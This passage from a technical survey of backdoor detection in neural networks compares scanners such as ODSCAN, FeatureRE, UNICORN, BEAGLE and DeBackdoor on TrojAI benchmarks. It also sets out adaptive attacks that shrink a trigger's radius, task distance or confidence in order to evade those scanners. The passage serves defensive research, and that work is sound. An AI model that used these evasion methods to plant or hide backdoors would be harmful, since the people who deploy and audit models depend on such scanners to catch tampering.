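An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, so an attacker has more effects to choose from. In TrojAI's object-detection rounds, a trigger could delete a box, add one, move one or change its label. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a patch on a zebra makes the detector miss that zebra while it still finds all the others. Other triggers affect every object of a class, even when placed in the background.

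*ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, explains that this makes the search much larger. The scanner has to find the target label, the trigger's position and the box that the trigger affects. A 300 by 300 pixel image contains about two billion possible boxes. If both the trigger and the affected box can be anywhere, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations for each target label.

Gradient descent also cannot work on the detector's final output. SSD, a common detector, first produces 8,732 candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence. It then discards duplicates and low-confidence candidates, which leaves about eight per picture on a standard dataset. Because each box is either kept or discarded, a small change to the trigger often changes nothing in the output, and the search has no gradient to follow. ODSCAN therefore searches on the candidates before the detector discards any.

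Cheng and colleagues adapted several older scanners to object detectors and timed them. Neural Cleanse, its extension TABOR and the improved search by Tao and colleagues each averaged about 50 hours per model, far over TrojAI's ten-minute limit. Neural Cleanse's times ranged from about two hours to nearly a week, depending on the dataset and the type of detector. Reese and colleagues count ABS among these slow scanners, but in Cheng and colleagues' tests it took only about eight minutes, and its weakness was poor accuracy.

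ODSCAN took about seven minutes on average. To reduce the number of class pairs, it first pastes random patches on or near objects of each class, measures how high the model then scores every other label, and keeps the five pairs with the highest scores. Like K-Arm's quick check, this step depends on whether implanting the backdoor brought the source and target classes closer together. Cheng and colleagues tested the step on 36 backdoored models. The five pairs included the true one in 35 models, but keeping only two pairs would have missed it in eight.

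For each remaining pair, ODSCAN tries the trigger only on or near the object it is meant to affect. Cheng and colleagues found that a patch far from the object often had no effect in TrojAI's models, and that triggers that worked from a distance also worked close up.

ODSCAN then reduces all four effects to changes of label, so it can use the same kind of search for each. Most of the candidate boxes are labeled "background" and never appear in the output. When a trigger seems to move a box, the original box has become background and a hidden box nearby has taken the object's label. Deleting a box involves only the first of these changes, and adding one involves only the second.

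ODSCAN also does not require anyone to predict which hidden box will appear. Its search starts by pushing all the relevant boxes towards the target label. After about 20 passes, a few boxes respond slightly more than the rest. ODSCAN then gives each box a weight equal to the box's confidence in the target label, so the search soon concentrates on the boxes that respond.

A rough reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to expose a backdoor in an image classifier, but many of TrojAI's object detectors respond only to a nearly exact copy. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the correct position, size and target label for a trigger that was a grey triangle, but its reconstruction still rarely worked. ODSCAN, which searches only for polygons inside a small square, recovered the triangle almost exactly. In a test on 24 models, removing this restriction lowered ODSCAN's accuracy from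 92% to 71%.

Cheng and colleagues evaluated ODSCAN on 594 models and report an average accuracy of 0.94, against 0.61 for the adapted scanners. The percentages in their direct comparison correspond to a set of 265 models, in which ODSCAN missed 6 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 136 clean ones. The adapted scanners did little better than calling every model clean, which would have been right 51% of the time. In a separate test on driving scenes, where the trigger made the detector label pedestrians as cars, ODSCAN classified 19 of 20 models correctly.

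ODSCAN probably did better here than it would on other triggers, because the method closely fits TrojAI's. Most of the triggers were 5% to 10% as wide as the picture, and ODSCAN's default square is 6% as wide. When Cheng and colleagues widened the square to 25%, ODSCAN found only 3 of 12 backdoored models. A buyer who does not know the trigger's size would have to search with squares of several sizes, which would take longer and give more chances for a false alarm.

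### When conditions combine

When a trigger's condition depends only on the input's class, a faster search nearly solves the problem. A trigger that works on five source classes also works on each of them separately, so a scanner needs to search at most the pairs of source and target classes, and K-Arm and ODSCAN can usually skip most of those.

Backdoors that require a combination of conditions are harder to find. A scanner that had to try nine positions and eight colours separately for each of the 1,806 pairs would need 130,032 searches. It can usually avoid this because gradient descent adjusts position and colour within a single search, but that works only if a partly correct trigger already changes the model's output a little. If a backdoor needs two conditions at once and neither has any effect alone, the search may have no useful gradient.

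In a model that answers questions about pictures, for example, a backdoor may require both a patch in the picture and a particular word in the question. TIJO, a scanner by TrojAI's SRI team, searches for both parts together. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92. But its designers knew that the trigger had two parts and where each would be. A scanner built for this combination may well miss a different one.

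Some combinations are easier to find. Cheng and colleagues also tested backdoors in which two ordinary objects in the same picture, such as a traffic light and a sign, make the detector mislabel one of them or report an object that is not there. ODSCAN detected 39 of 40 such models. A clean picture of a traffic light meets half of the condition, so the search only has to produce a patch that resembles the sign.

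An adaptive attacker can also attack the shortcuts that make these scanners fast. Shen and colleagues trained models to give the target label a low score on clean pictures, which undermines K-Arm's quick check. In a test on ten small image classifiers, a strong version of this attack lowered the detection rate from 100% to 40%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 65.5%, a loss that a buyer might notice. A milder version lowered detection to 70% and clean accuracy to 71.4%.

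Cheng and colleagues tried a similar attack on ODSCAN, using backdoors that give the target label only moderate confidence. The backdoors barely reduced clean accuracy. ODSCAN still reconstructed triggers that worked on every picture, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that it withstands the attack. But with these triggers, the backdoored models' confidence in the target label was only 0.50 to 0.73, and by default ODSCAN reports a backdoor only if that confidence is at least 0.8. Lowering the threshold would catch these models but also cause more false alarms, because patches that ODSCAN found in clean models reached an average confidence of about 0.8.

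## Triggers without a fixed pattern

The class-conditional triggers that K-Arm and ODSCAN look for work only on certain pictures, but they are still patches, and the attacker stamps the same polygon each time. Other backdoors respond to a change whose pixels differ from one picture to the next, so a search for one mask and one pattern cannot find an exact trigger.

### From colour filters to ordinary objects

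Of these triggers, colour filters are the most similar to a patch. The Instagram-style filters in TrojAI's models, such as Nashville and Toaster, recolour the whole picture by a fixed rule. They violate the assumption that the trigger is small, and a mask and a pattern cannot express every filter.

A warp shifts parts of the picture slightly without changing their colours. WaNet, the attack that most later scanners use as a test, makes these shifts so small and smooth that people can hardly tell the warped picture from the original. In an example from *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), the changed pixels lie along the outlines of objects. Outlines differ between pictures, so no single pattern reproduces the warp on all of them.

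A style trigger gives an image the look of something else, such as elephant skin, while keeping its content recognisable. The DFST attack does this with a generative network and changes almost every pixel. The trigger has no fixed pattern, and the simple recolouring formula that ABS uses for filters probably cannot describe it.

A network generates input-aware triggers, with a different pattern for each picture. This violates the scanner's assumption that one pattern works on every picture, even if the patterns are faint or small.

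A composite trigger combines ordinary features, as when a picture of a truck replaces half of the original image. It is far too large for the outlier test. Even if a scanner reconstructed the truck, it would still have to distinguish a planted trigger from a feature the model had learned normally. A method called EX-RAY addresses this problem.

A natural-object trigger is an ordinary object, such as a fork, that is physically present in the photographed scene, so nobody edits the picture. Any fork activates the backdoor. The function *A* then represents putting an object in front of the camera, and a scanner has no formula in pixels to search over. Language models can have similar triggers that depend on the meaning of a text.

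### What subtlety costs the attacker

Subtler triggers may be less reliable. The best evidence for this comes from work on interpretability tools, which are meant to show people what a network responds to. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier and tested whether such tools helped people discover the triggers. A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning added four more backdoors, and entrants had to find their triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

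According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the patch triggers worked on 92.0% to 98.0% of pictures. An elephant-skin style worked on 100% and a jellybean style on 96.0%. A fork, meant to make the model label any picture "cicada", worked on only 30.8%.

Some triggers without a fixed pattern are reliable. The styles worked about as well as the patches, and *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports attack success rates of 98% for WaNet and 92% for input-aware triggers on small colour pictures. (This is a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse.) There are at least two possible reasons for the fork's lower success rate. Forks vary in size, angle and surroundings, which makes them harder to learn than a stamped patch. Casper and colleagues also used an automatic detector to find training pictures that already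 contained the object, and relabelled only a tiny share of the training set. A more determined attacker might get a higher success rate.

A trigger that works 30.8% of the time can still do harm. If attempts succeeded independently of each other, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time. A low success rate may also help the attacker avoid detection, because scanners usually report a trigger only if it works on nearly every picture.

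### Older scanners on the new triggers

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared their own scanner, FeatureRE, with several older ones. They trained 20 backdoored classifiers on small colour pictures for each of four kinds of trigger, and mixed each set with 20 clean classifiers. The table shows how many of the 20 backdoored models each scanner found.

| Trigger | ABS | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
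| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour filter | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 3 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| False alarms among 20 clean models | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The older scanners did well on patches and missed nearly all the input-aware triggers. But scanners do not always find visible triggers more easily than nearly invisible ones. K-Arm found nine of the models with the almost invisible warp and none of those with the visible filter. A likely reason is that a small pattern can imitate the curly lines in warped pictures, which is how Tao and colleagues explained their own success with WaNet. A filter that recolours everything evenly may leave no such local feature.

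The accuracy of ABS also depends on its settings. Cheng, Tao and colleagues ran it on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, where a scanner that labelled every model clean would score 0.50. With its settings for patches, ABS scored 0.93 when the trigger was a universal patch and 0.68 when it was the Nashville filter. With its settings for filters, it scored 0.90 on Nashville and 0.80 on patches. Neither version did much better than 0.50 on the Toaster filter, where they scored 0.58 and 0.60. Nashville only rescales the values in a colour channel, which the formula in ABS can describe, while other filters have more complicated effects.

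The usual remedy is to try every setting and report a backdoor if any of them finds a trigger. Cheng, Tao and colleagues point out that this worked in TrojAI because the organisers published the types of trigger, their sizes and their possible positions before each round. Someone buying a model doesn't get this information. Trying more settings also produces more false alarms. If five settings each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, and their errors are independent, about 23% of clean models will be wrongly flagged by at least one.

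### Searching among the features

FeatureRE starts from the trigger's effect on the network's features, the long list of numbers that represent a picture near the network's output. A backdoor has to produce the target label whatever else is in the picture, so Wang, Mei and colleagues expected a few features to carry the trigger, and the others to make no difference once those few have the right values.

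Suppose a layer had only three features and the trigger always set the third to 9. One triggered picture might give (2, 5, 9) and another (7, 1, 9). The first two numbers still describe each picture's ordinary content, and both points lie on the plane where the third number is 9. Real networks have many features, and Wang, Mei and colleagues call the equivalent set there a hyperplane. They plotted the features of networks with six kinds of backdoor, including a filter, WaNet and an input-aware trigger. In each case, most triggered pictures lay close to such a hyperplane, and the clean pictures did not.

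To search for this plane, FeatureRE splits the network in two, *f(x) = h(g(x))*, where *g* computes the features and *h* turns them into a label. By default it makes the split at the last convolutional layer. It then looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* over the features such that

*h((1 − m) · g(x) + m · p)*

gives the target label for clean pictures *x*. This is the Neural Cleanse formula moved from the pixels to the features, and the mask may cover at most about 5% of them.

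On its own, this search could choose feature values that no picture ever produces, because features, unlike pixels, have no natural limits. FeatureRE prevents this by training a second network at the same time, which repaints pictures and serves as the trigger function *A*. The pattern *p* is the average of the repainted pictures' masked features. The repainted pictures must stay close to the originals, and their masked features must vary little from one picture to the next, which keeps them near a single plane. If pasting *p* into the features of clean pictures gives the target label more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

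Its accuracy averaged 93% over six combinations of data, network and trigger. In smaller tests, it detected nine of ten models in which each class had its own target, and four of five that used larger photographs with a different invisible pattern for each one. But it needs about ten clean pictures per class, and its accuracy dropped markedly with fewer, so a buyer would often have to collect more pictures than came with the model.

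An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can try to break its central assumption, that the features carrying the trigger are independent of the rest. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models that violate this assumption. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the models' clean accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 93.7%. They take this as support for their theory, since the attacker had to give up some clean accuracy and some attack success. A buyer can notice the lost accuracy only by knowing how accurate a model without a backdoor would have been. A buyer who requires 85% would accept this model, and FeatureRE would do only moderately better than guessing.

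### Learning the space in which a trigger is simple

The same team's next scanner, UNICORN (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), still uses a mask and a pattern, but also searches for a way to represent the picture. Suppose a trigger sets every picture to the same average brightness. Dark pictures become lighter and bright ones darker, so no single mask and pattern over the pixels can describe the trigger. If the picture is instead stored as its average brightness and each pixel's difference from that average, the trigger replaces only the average.

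UNICORN writes such a change of description as a function *φ*, with an inverse *φ⁻¹* that turns the new description back into pixels. The trigger is then

*A(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p)*

For an ordinary patch, *φ* does nothing and the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. For other triggers, *φ* is not known in advance, so the scanner trains one neural network to act as *φ* and another to act as its inverse while it searches for the mask and the pattern.

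Two networks can learn almost any change to a picture, including many unrelated to a backdoor, so UNICORN imposes four limits. Converting a picture to the new description and back must return nearly the same picture. The mask may cover only about 10% of the new description. The triggered picture must look like the original by a standard measure of visual similarity. As in FeatureRE, a small part of the network's internal activations must be enough to produce the target label, whichever clean picture supplies the other activations. This last limit is especially important. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed it in tests on one type of network, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from about 94% to about 65%.

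With all four limits, the reconstructed triggers worked on 95.6% of pictures on average in tests on eight attacks: a patch, two patterns blended into the whole picture, three colour filters, WaNet and an attack that reduces the number of colour levels. This figure measures only how well UNICORN reconstructs a trigger in a model that has one. To tell backdoored models from clean ones, the search also has to fail on clean models, which the figure does not measure.

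Wang, Mei and colleagues tested detection on fewer attacks and a single type of network. UNICORN detected 19 of 20 models with a patch trigger, all 20 with a filter and 18 of 20 with WaNet's warp, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. K-Arm detected all 20 models with a patch, none with a filter and nine with a warp, and flagged no clean models. UNICORN is therefore far better on filters and warps, but K-Arm would have been slightly better for a buyer worried only about patches. K-Arm would probably also have been faster, since UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

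### Building a scanner from captured attacks

BEAGLE is designed for use after an attack has been discovered, when an analyst has the model and some of the pictures that caused its strange errors. Cheng, Tao and colleagues assume that the analyst has ten triggered pictures and 100 clean ones per model, along with a generative network that can produce realistic pictures of the same general kind.

BEAGLE first separates each triggered image into a clean image and a trigger. It starts with neither, so it alternates between improving its estimates of the two, and a better estimate of one helps it improve the other. Removing the estimated trigger should leave a realistic image that the model classifies correctly. Adding the trigger back should reproduce the original triggered image, and adding it to other clean images should make the model give them the target label.

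The trigger can be either a mask and pattern or a transformation in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of the nine old pixels in the three-by-three square around it, plus a constant. The weights can differ from place to place. Putting all the weight on the middle pixel gives a simple colour filter. Putting it all on the left-hand neighbour shifts that part of the picture one pixel to the right, which is how BEAGLE can imitate a warp.

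Next, BEAGLE groups similar triggers and calculates the average and spread of their properties. In one set of TrojAI models, the polygons covered 1,317 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 284. When BEAGLE scans a new model, it penalises masks smaller than 1,033 or larger than 1,600 pixels. Neural Cleanse always prefers the smallest mask, whereas BEAGLE penalises tiny patterns that happen to fool a clean model. On one TrojAI round, adding this size penalty to Neural Cleanse cut its false alarms from 85 to 21 among 552 clean models, but raised the number of backdoored models it missed from 7 to 16 out of 92.

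The gains were larger for triggers without a fixed pattern. On small colour images, ABS alone missed 25 of 30 models with WaNet and 24 of 30 with the DFST style trigger. With the search that BEAGLE built from five other models of each kind, ABS missed three of the WaNet models and five of the DFST models.

A scanner built from one kind of attack is of little use against another. Cheng, Tao and colleagues ran BEAGLE's patch and filter scanners on 20 models backdoored with WaNet. The patch scanner found none of them and the filter scanner found two. The scanner built from WaNet samples correctly classified 93% of the models in the same test. So BEAGLE can help later victims of an attack if an earlier victim noticed it and kept the evidence.

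### Searching a catalogue of trigger families

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a developer who wants to put someone else's model into a safety-critical system. Like any scanner user, this developer lacks the training data, and has no collection of clean and backdoored models for comparison. The model may also arrive as a sealed program or an online service, which the developer can run but cannot look inside. Without access to the model's internals, the developer cannot use gradient descent, which rules out FeatureRE, UNICORN and most of the older scanners.

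DeBackdoor has templates for patches, blended patterns, filters, warps and faint noise. Each template turns a family of triggers into a list of numbers to search over. The warp template follows WaNet's construction, which shifts the picture at each point of a coarse grid, three to six points a side, and bends it smoothly in between. Each shift takes two numbers, so the search is over only 18 to 72 numbers, however large the picture is.

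For each target label, DeBackdoor searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change, keeping any change that improves the trigger. Early on, it also keeps many changes that make the trigger worse, so that it can leave dead ends, but it keeps fewer of these as the search goes on. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing reaches the best solution if it runs for long enough, but these proofs give no guarantee for the 10,000 steps or fewer that they used.

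The attack success rate is a poor guide for this search, because a small improvement rarely changes any label. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each picture, it subtracts the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the target label. It passes the difference *δ* through the curve

*1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))*

and averages the results over the pictures. Suppose a change to the trigger raises *δ* from −0.9 to −0.1. The target label still loses, so the attack success rate stays at zero, but with *λ* = 10 the smoothed score for this picture rises from 0.0001 to 0.27. The search can tell that it is getting closer.

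DeBackdoor reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on WaNet in every setting that Popovic and colleagues tried, though this is less impressive because its template has the same form as the attack. Their result on LIRA is more surprising. LIRA draws different faint noise for each picture, yet DeBackdoor separated backdoored from clean models perfectly by searching for one fixed noise pattern. The models had learned to respond to a fixed pattern as a by-product of the attack. DeBackdoor also had no specific template for two newer attacks, one of which generates patches that vary in appearance and position, but it detected both with the ordinary patch template.

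Triggers limited to certain classes were still harder to find. For a filter trigger on traffic signs, DeBackdoor found 96% of the backdoored models when the trigger worked on all classes and 74% when it worked on only one, with false alarms on 4% of clean models in both cases. Searching every pair of classes is also slow. One search for a patch takes about a minute on a graphics card for the larger traffic-sign models, so all 1,806 pairs would take about 30 hours. At the same speed, the 999,000 pairs of an ImageNet model would take nearly two years, though a developer could spread the work over many machines.

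Popovic and colleagues also tried a natural trigger. Their backdoored models mislabeled any ram in a green meadow but labeled other rams correctly. DeBackdoor detected all of these models and flagged no clean ones, while ABS detected 31% and Neural Cleanse none. This is encouraging because the trigger has no obvious template. But a meadow is mostly a large area of green, which a filter or a blended pattern might imitate. An object with a definite shape, such as a fork or a chair, could be much harder to imitate.

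### What each search still assumes

All four methods cover more triggers than Neural Cleanse did, but each relies on different assumptions about the trigger. FeatureRE assumes that the features carrying the trigger are independent of the others. UNICORN assumes that the picture can be represented in some way that makes the trigger a small replacement. Both also require the triggered picture to look much like the original. BEAGLE needs captured samples of the same kind of attack. DeBackdoor needs a template close enough to the trigger, and Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which may miss a new attack until someone adds a description of it.

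A search over every possible change to a picture would avoid these assumptions, but it would find "triggers" in clean models too. In BEAGLE's tests on WaNet, the patterns that the original ABS search found in clean models worked on 20% of pictures on average. With BEAGLE's more flexible formula, they worked on 80%, not far below the 88% at which ABS reports a backdoor. DeBackdoor had similar trouble with patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. A patch of that size can redraw the digit, so even clean models seemed to have triggers, and the ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.9. Many of these accidental triggers turned other digits into an 8.

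The by-product triggers are the best reason for optimism about scanning. They explain how DeBackdoor could expose LIRA by using a fixed noise pattern, and probably why some older scanners caught WaNet. But an attacker who knows about them can try to remove them, for instance by training the model to ignore simple patterns that resemble the real trigger. The results above don't show how well DeBackdoor would detect a backdoor designed to evade its templates.

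Of the main detection experiments for these four scanners, only BEAGLE's included a style change, only DeBackdoor's included a natural trigger, and none included composite triggers. A composite trigger that replaces half of the picture with a truck would violate FeatureRE and UNICORN's requirement that the triggered picture resemble the original. Cheng, Tao and colleagues note that their mask formula can express such a trigger, but a search may still fail to find it. The evidence is also limited to pictures. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt a detection method to another kind of data, and that a method that works well on one kind often fails on another.

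DeBackdoor's most basic assumption is that a backdoored model must have a trigger with a high success rate, typically above 95%. Popovic and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily break this assumption because a high success rate is part of what makes a backdoor useful. The fork trigger in the SaTML competition broke it, with a success rate of 30.8%. A scanner could still catch such a model if a simpler by-product trigger worked more often than the intended trigger. Otherwise the scanner would have to lower its threshold, but patterns found in clean models can reach similar success rates. DeBackdoor's best warps for clean models had average smoothed scores of 29% to 48%.

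## What implanting changes in a model's behaviour

A scanner can expose a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger, because training usually teaches the model to respond to many near-copies of it as well. To evade trigger inversion, an attacker can therefore keep a simple trigger, such as a plain yellow square, and reduce the number of near-copies that work.

### Change rate and effective radius

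In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied why inversion by gradient descent succeeds so often. They define a trigger's effective radius as the smallest change to the trigger that makes the model stop giving the target label, averaged over many triggered pictures. The change rate is how steeply the model's output changes around a triggered picture. A small radius goes with a high change rate, because the output has to switch from the target to another label over a shorter distance.

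Suppose a trigger is one pixel with a brightness of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a model with two labels. If the backdoor works for any brightness from 0.5 to 0.9, the radius is 0.2. The target's probability falls from 1 at the centre to 0.5 at the edge, so the change rate is about 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. If the backdoor works only from 0.69 to 0.71, the radius is 0.01 and the change rate is about 50. A search that starts at a random brightness lands inside the wide range 40% of the time and inside the narrow one 2% of the time. A search that moves in steps of 0.05 can also skip over the narrow range.

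Backdoors implanted by ordinary methods respond to a wide range of variations on their triggers. Zhu and colleagues found that backdoored models often tolerate more noise on the trigger than on the features they use for their intended task. They attribute this to the simplicity of most triggers, such as geometric shapes, which are easier to learn than the appearance of a dog or a truck.

They then compared ten kinds of backdoor on small colour pictures, using ten clean models and ten backdoored models of each kind. Neural Cleanse detected backdoors with a larger radius more easily, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in its ROC-AUC (*r*² = 0.60). This correlation does not establish that a larger radius makes backdoors easier to detect, because there were only ten kinds of backdoor and they also differed in other ways.

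The GRASP attack is a more direct test because it keeps the trigger and changes only how the model responds to it. It raises the change rate, which shrinks the radius. The table shows the scanners' ROC-AUC for a patch trigger on small colour images.

| Scanner | Ordinary implanting | Smaller radius |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| K-Arm | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tao and colleagues' search | 0.92 | 0.80 |

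The first three scanners did little better than guessing on the backdoors with the smaller radius. The triggers they reconstructed were also of little use for repairing the models. When Zhu and colleagues retrained an ordinary backdoored model to ignore the trigger that TABOR had reconstructed, the success rate of the real trigger changed by 97.5 percentage points. For a model backdoored with the smaller radius, it changed by only 1.5 points.

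The table does not support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that their attack defeats all known gradient-based inversion. The search by Tao and colleagues still ranked four of five pairs of models correctly. K-Arm also lost little on some of the subtler attacks. On handwritten digits, its ROC-AUC for an attack called IMC fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The samples were also small, as the team trained just 24 models per attack across three datasets and four types of network.

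Zhu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse with three optimisation methods and step sizes well below the usual range, but its ROC-AUC stayed around 0.55, close to chance, even at the smallest step size. Smaller steps make the search less likely to jump over the trigger, but they do not help if it starts in the wrong place. A search without gradients, such as DeBackdoor's, may face a similar problem, since random changes are also less likely to hit a smaller target.

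The mathematical explanation covers only simplified cases. One proof covers functions of one variable whose graphs are made of straight segments, and shows that a wider dip around the best solution makes the search more likely to end there. Another covers functions of many variables that satisfy a condition ruling out false minima, and shows that the search converges faster when the change rate near the solution is low. Real networks have both many variables and false minima, so the evidence for the explanation is mostly experimental.

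### Task distance

The effective radius helps explain why inversion sometimes fails. But in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for a quantity that would indicate how detectable a backdoor is by any method. They describe a task by how often each input-label pair occurs. A clean model learns the primary task, while a backdoored model learns the backdoor task, which adds triggered inputs with the target label.

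The task distance *d* ranges from 0, when the two tasks are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the tasks and draws a single labelled picture from it. A judge who knows both tasks perfectly can name the chosen task with probability (1 + *d*) / 2, which is no better than guessing when *d* is 0.

Four quantities control the distance:

- *B* is the set of clean inputs on which the trigger works, and Pr(*B*) is their share of ordinary inputs. If the trigger works on one of ten equally common classes, Pr(*B*) is 0.1.
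- κ measures how rare the trigger is in ordinary data. If inputs from *B* turn up 1,000 times as often without the trigger as with it, κ is 1,000.
- β is the weight of triggered inputs in the backdoor task, relative to the clean inputs in *B*. At β = 0.1, there is one triggered input for every ten clean ones.
- Δ measures how much the correct outputs for triggered inputs differ between the two tasks. It is close to 1 if the backdoor task demands a confident "speed limit" where the primary task demands "stop", and close to 0 if both demand nearly the same probabilities.

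Tang and colleagues write *S* for the last quantity, while Reese and colleagues write Δ in the TrojAI report. The theorem applies if triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor task as in ordinary data, which means κβ ≥ 1. It gives the bounds

*(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)*

where *Z* = 1 − Pr(*B*)/κ + β · Pr(*B*) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Pr(*B*) is 0.1 and κ is 1,000. With β = 1, *Z* is 1 − 0.0001 + 0.1 = 1.0999, and the upper bound on the distance is 0.1 / 1.0999, or about 0.091. With β = 0.1, *Z* is 1.0099 and the upper bound falls to about 0.0099. The judge would be right 54.5% of the time at a distance of 0.091 and 50.5% of the time at 0.0099.

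In both cases the lower bound is at most 0.0001 below the upper one, whatever the value of Δ. An attacker with such a rare trigger therefore gains almost nothing by making the outputs look more normal. To gain more, the attacker has to give triggered inputs less weight or make the trigger work on fewer inputs.

Disguising the outputs helps more if triggered inputs resemble ordinary data. With κ = 20, β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the distance is between about 0.0060 and 0.0100, so it could be 40% below its maximum. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that a stealthy backdoor must keep both its inputs and its outputs close to those of the primary task. They say most earlier attacks changed only one of the two.

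The theorem describes an ideal backdoor that affects only the intended inputs. Reese and colleagues extend it to real models by adding two other groups of affected inputs. Robust inputs carry a slightly altered trigger that still works. They increase Pr(*B*), so a trigger with a large effective radius also increases the task distance. Side-effect inputs carry no trigger, but the backdoored model responds to them differently than a clean model does, which increases β. Both groups make the backdoor easier to detect, and the attacker may not know about either.

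### How well the distance predicts detection

Tang and colleagues tested six kinds of backdoor against six detection methods, using 200 clean models and 200 backdoored models of each kind on each of four datasets. The table shows results for small colour pictures with three of the methods. The second column gives an estimate of *d* divided by β · Pr(*B*), so a value of 1.00 means the distance is about as large as it can be. MNTD trains a classifier on the outputs of example models. The team designed its own attack, TSA, to reduce this distance.

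| Backdoor | Relative distance | K-Arm accuracy | ABS accuracy | MNTD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Composite | 1.00 | 57% | 63% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 1.00 | 80% | 59% | 98% |
| Disguised internal features (WB) | 0.67 | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| TSA | 0.37 | 59% | 51% | 51% |

Guessing would score 50%. The composite trigger had a large distance, but K-Arm and ABS, which look for small patterns or single influential neurons, mostly missed it. MNTD detected it every time. Tang and colleagues define detectability by the best result of any method, so the composite backdoor counts as easy to detect. The two backdoors with the smallest distances were the hardest to detect.

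The distance is more useful for ranking backdoors than for measuring how safe an attacker is from detection. With one source class out of ten and β = 0.1, the patch backdoor's distance was only about 0.0098, so even a perfect judge who saw one random example would barely beat guessing. Yet K-Arm, ABS and MNTD classified every model correctly. Scanners don't depend on one random example, because they have the whole model and can search for inputs on which it behaves unusually.

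The estimates are rough. For the κ values that Tang and colleagues report, the theorem requires relative distances of at least 0.81 for WB and 0.53 for TSA, but they estimate only 0.67 and 0.37. The κ values depend on a second neural network's estimates of how likely each picture is in ordinary data, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

They also prove results that link the distance to whether a backdoor can be detected from outputs, weights and internal features. These proofs assume β = 1/κ, the smallest value the theorem allows. For the patch trigger this would be about 0.0025, far below the 0.1 used in the detection experiments. The proof about weights shows only that a large distance forces the weights apart, so a backdoor with a small distance could still leave a clear trace in them.

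### What stealth costs the attacker

An attacker can reduce the distance by lowering β, but the model then has fewer examples to learn the backdoor from. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the patch trigger's attack success rate was 99.97% at β = 0.1, 69.27% at 0.01 and 38.85% at 0.005. WB's rate fell from 83.38% to 7.69% over the same range. TSA was less affected and still succeeded 79.07% of the time at β = 0.005, so the drop in success rate depends heavily on how the attacker designs the trigger.

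An attacker can reduce the effective radius only so far before the trigger becomes easy to disable. Suppose a model's ordinary predictions survive noise of up to 0.05, while the trigger survives only up to 0.01. Someone running the model could add noise of 0.03 to every input and disable the trigger without affecting ordinary predictions. Zhu and colleagues therefore say that the trigger's radius should stay above that of the ordinary task. For ordinary patch backdoors, the trigger's radius started out much larger than the task's, so the attacker had plenty of room to reduce it.

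The available measurements only partly support the plausible idea that a narrow trigger should also be fragile in the physical world. A real sticker looks different in shade and sunlight, and from different distances and angles. If the model responds only to close copies of the trigger, many of these views should fail to activate the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues used digitally altered pictures to compare an ordinary patch backdoor with one that had a smaller radius. The table gives attack success rates for the mildest and most severe alterations.

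| Alteration | Ordinary, mild | Smaller radius, mild | Ordinary, severe | Smaller radius, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 91.2% | 90.0% | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| Contrast | 70.0% | 76.6% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| JPEG compression | 71.4% | 69.4% | 39.2% | 42.5% |

The narrower trigger did slightly worse under brightness changes and better under contrast changes, and the two triggers were comparable under most of the 15 kinds of alteration. One possible reason is that the effective radius measures the most damaging change to the trigger, and changes in lighting or compression are seldom the most damaging. The results are evidence against a large loss of reliability in edited pictures, including those with simulated weather and blur. The tests did not include printed and photographed triggers, so they don't show whether reliability drops in that case.

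Both triggers became unreliable under severe changes in contrast. A success rate of 7% or 14% would be too low for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work on a particular road at a particular moment. It may be enough for one who can repeatedly submit pictures to an online service, although each failure would leave another strange input in the service's records.

### TrojAI's test of unreliable backdoors

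Reese and colleagues report a test of whether backdoors that work less often are harder to detect. TrojAI had excluded models from its rounds if their backdoors did not work well enough. The test used some of these rejected models, which still performed acceptably on clean inputs, and scanners that teams had built for the more reliable backdoors.

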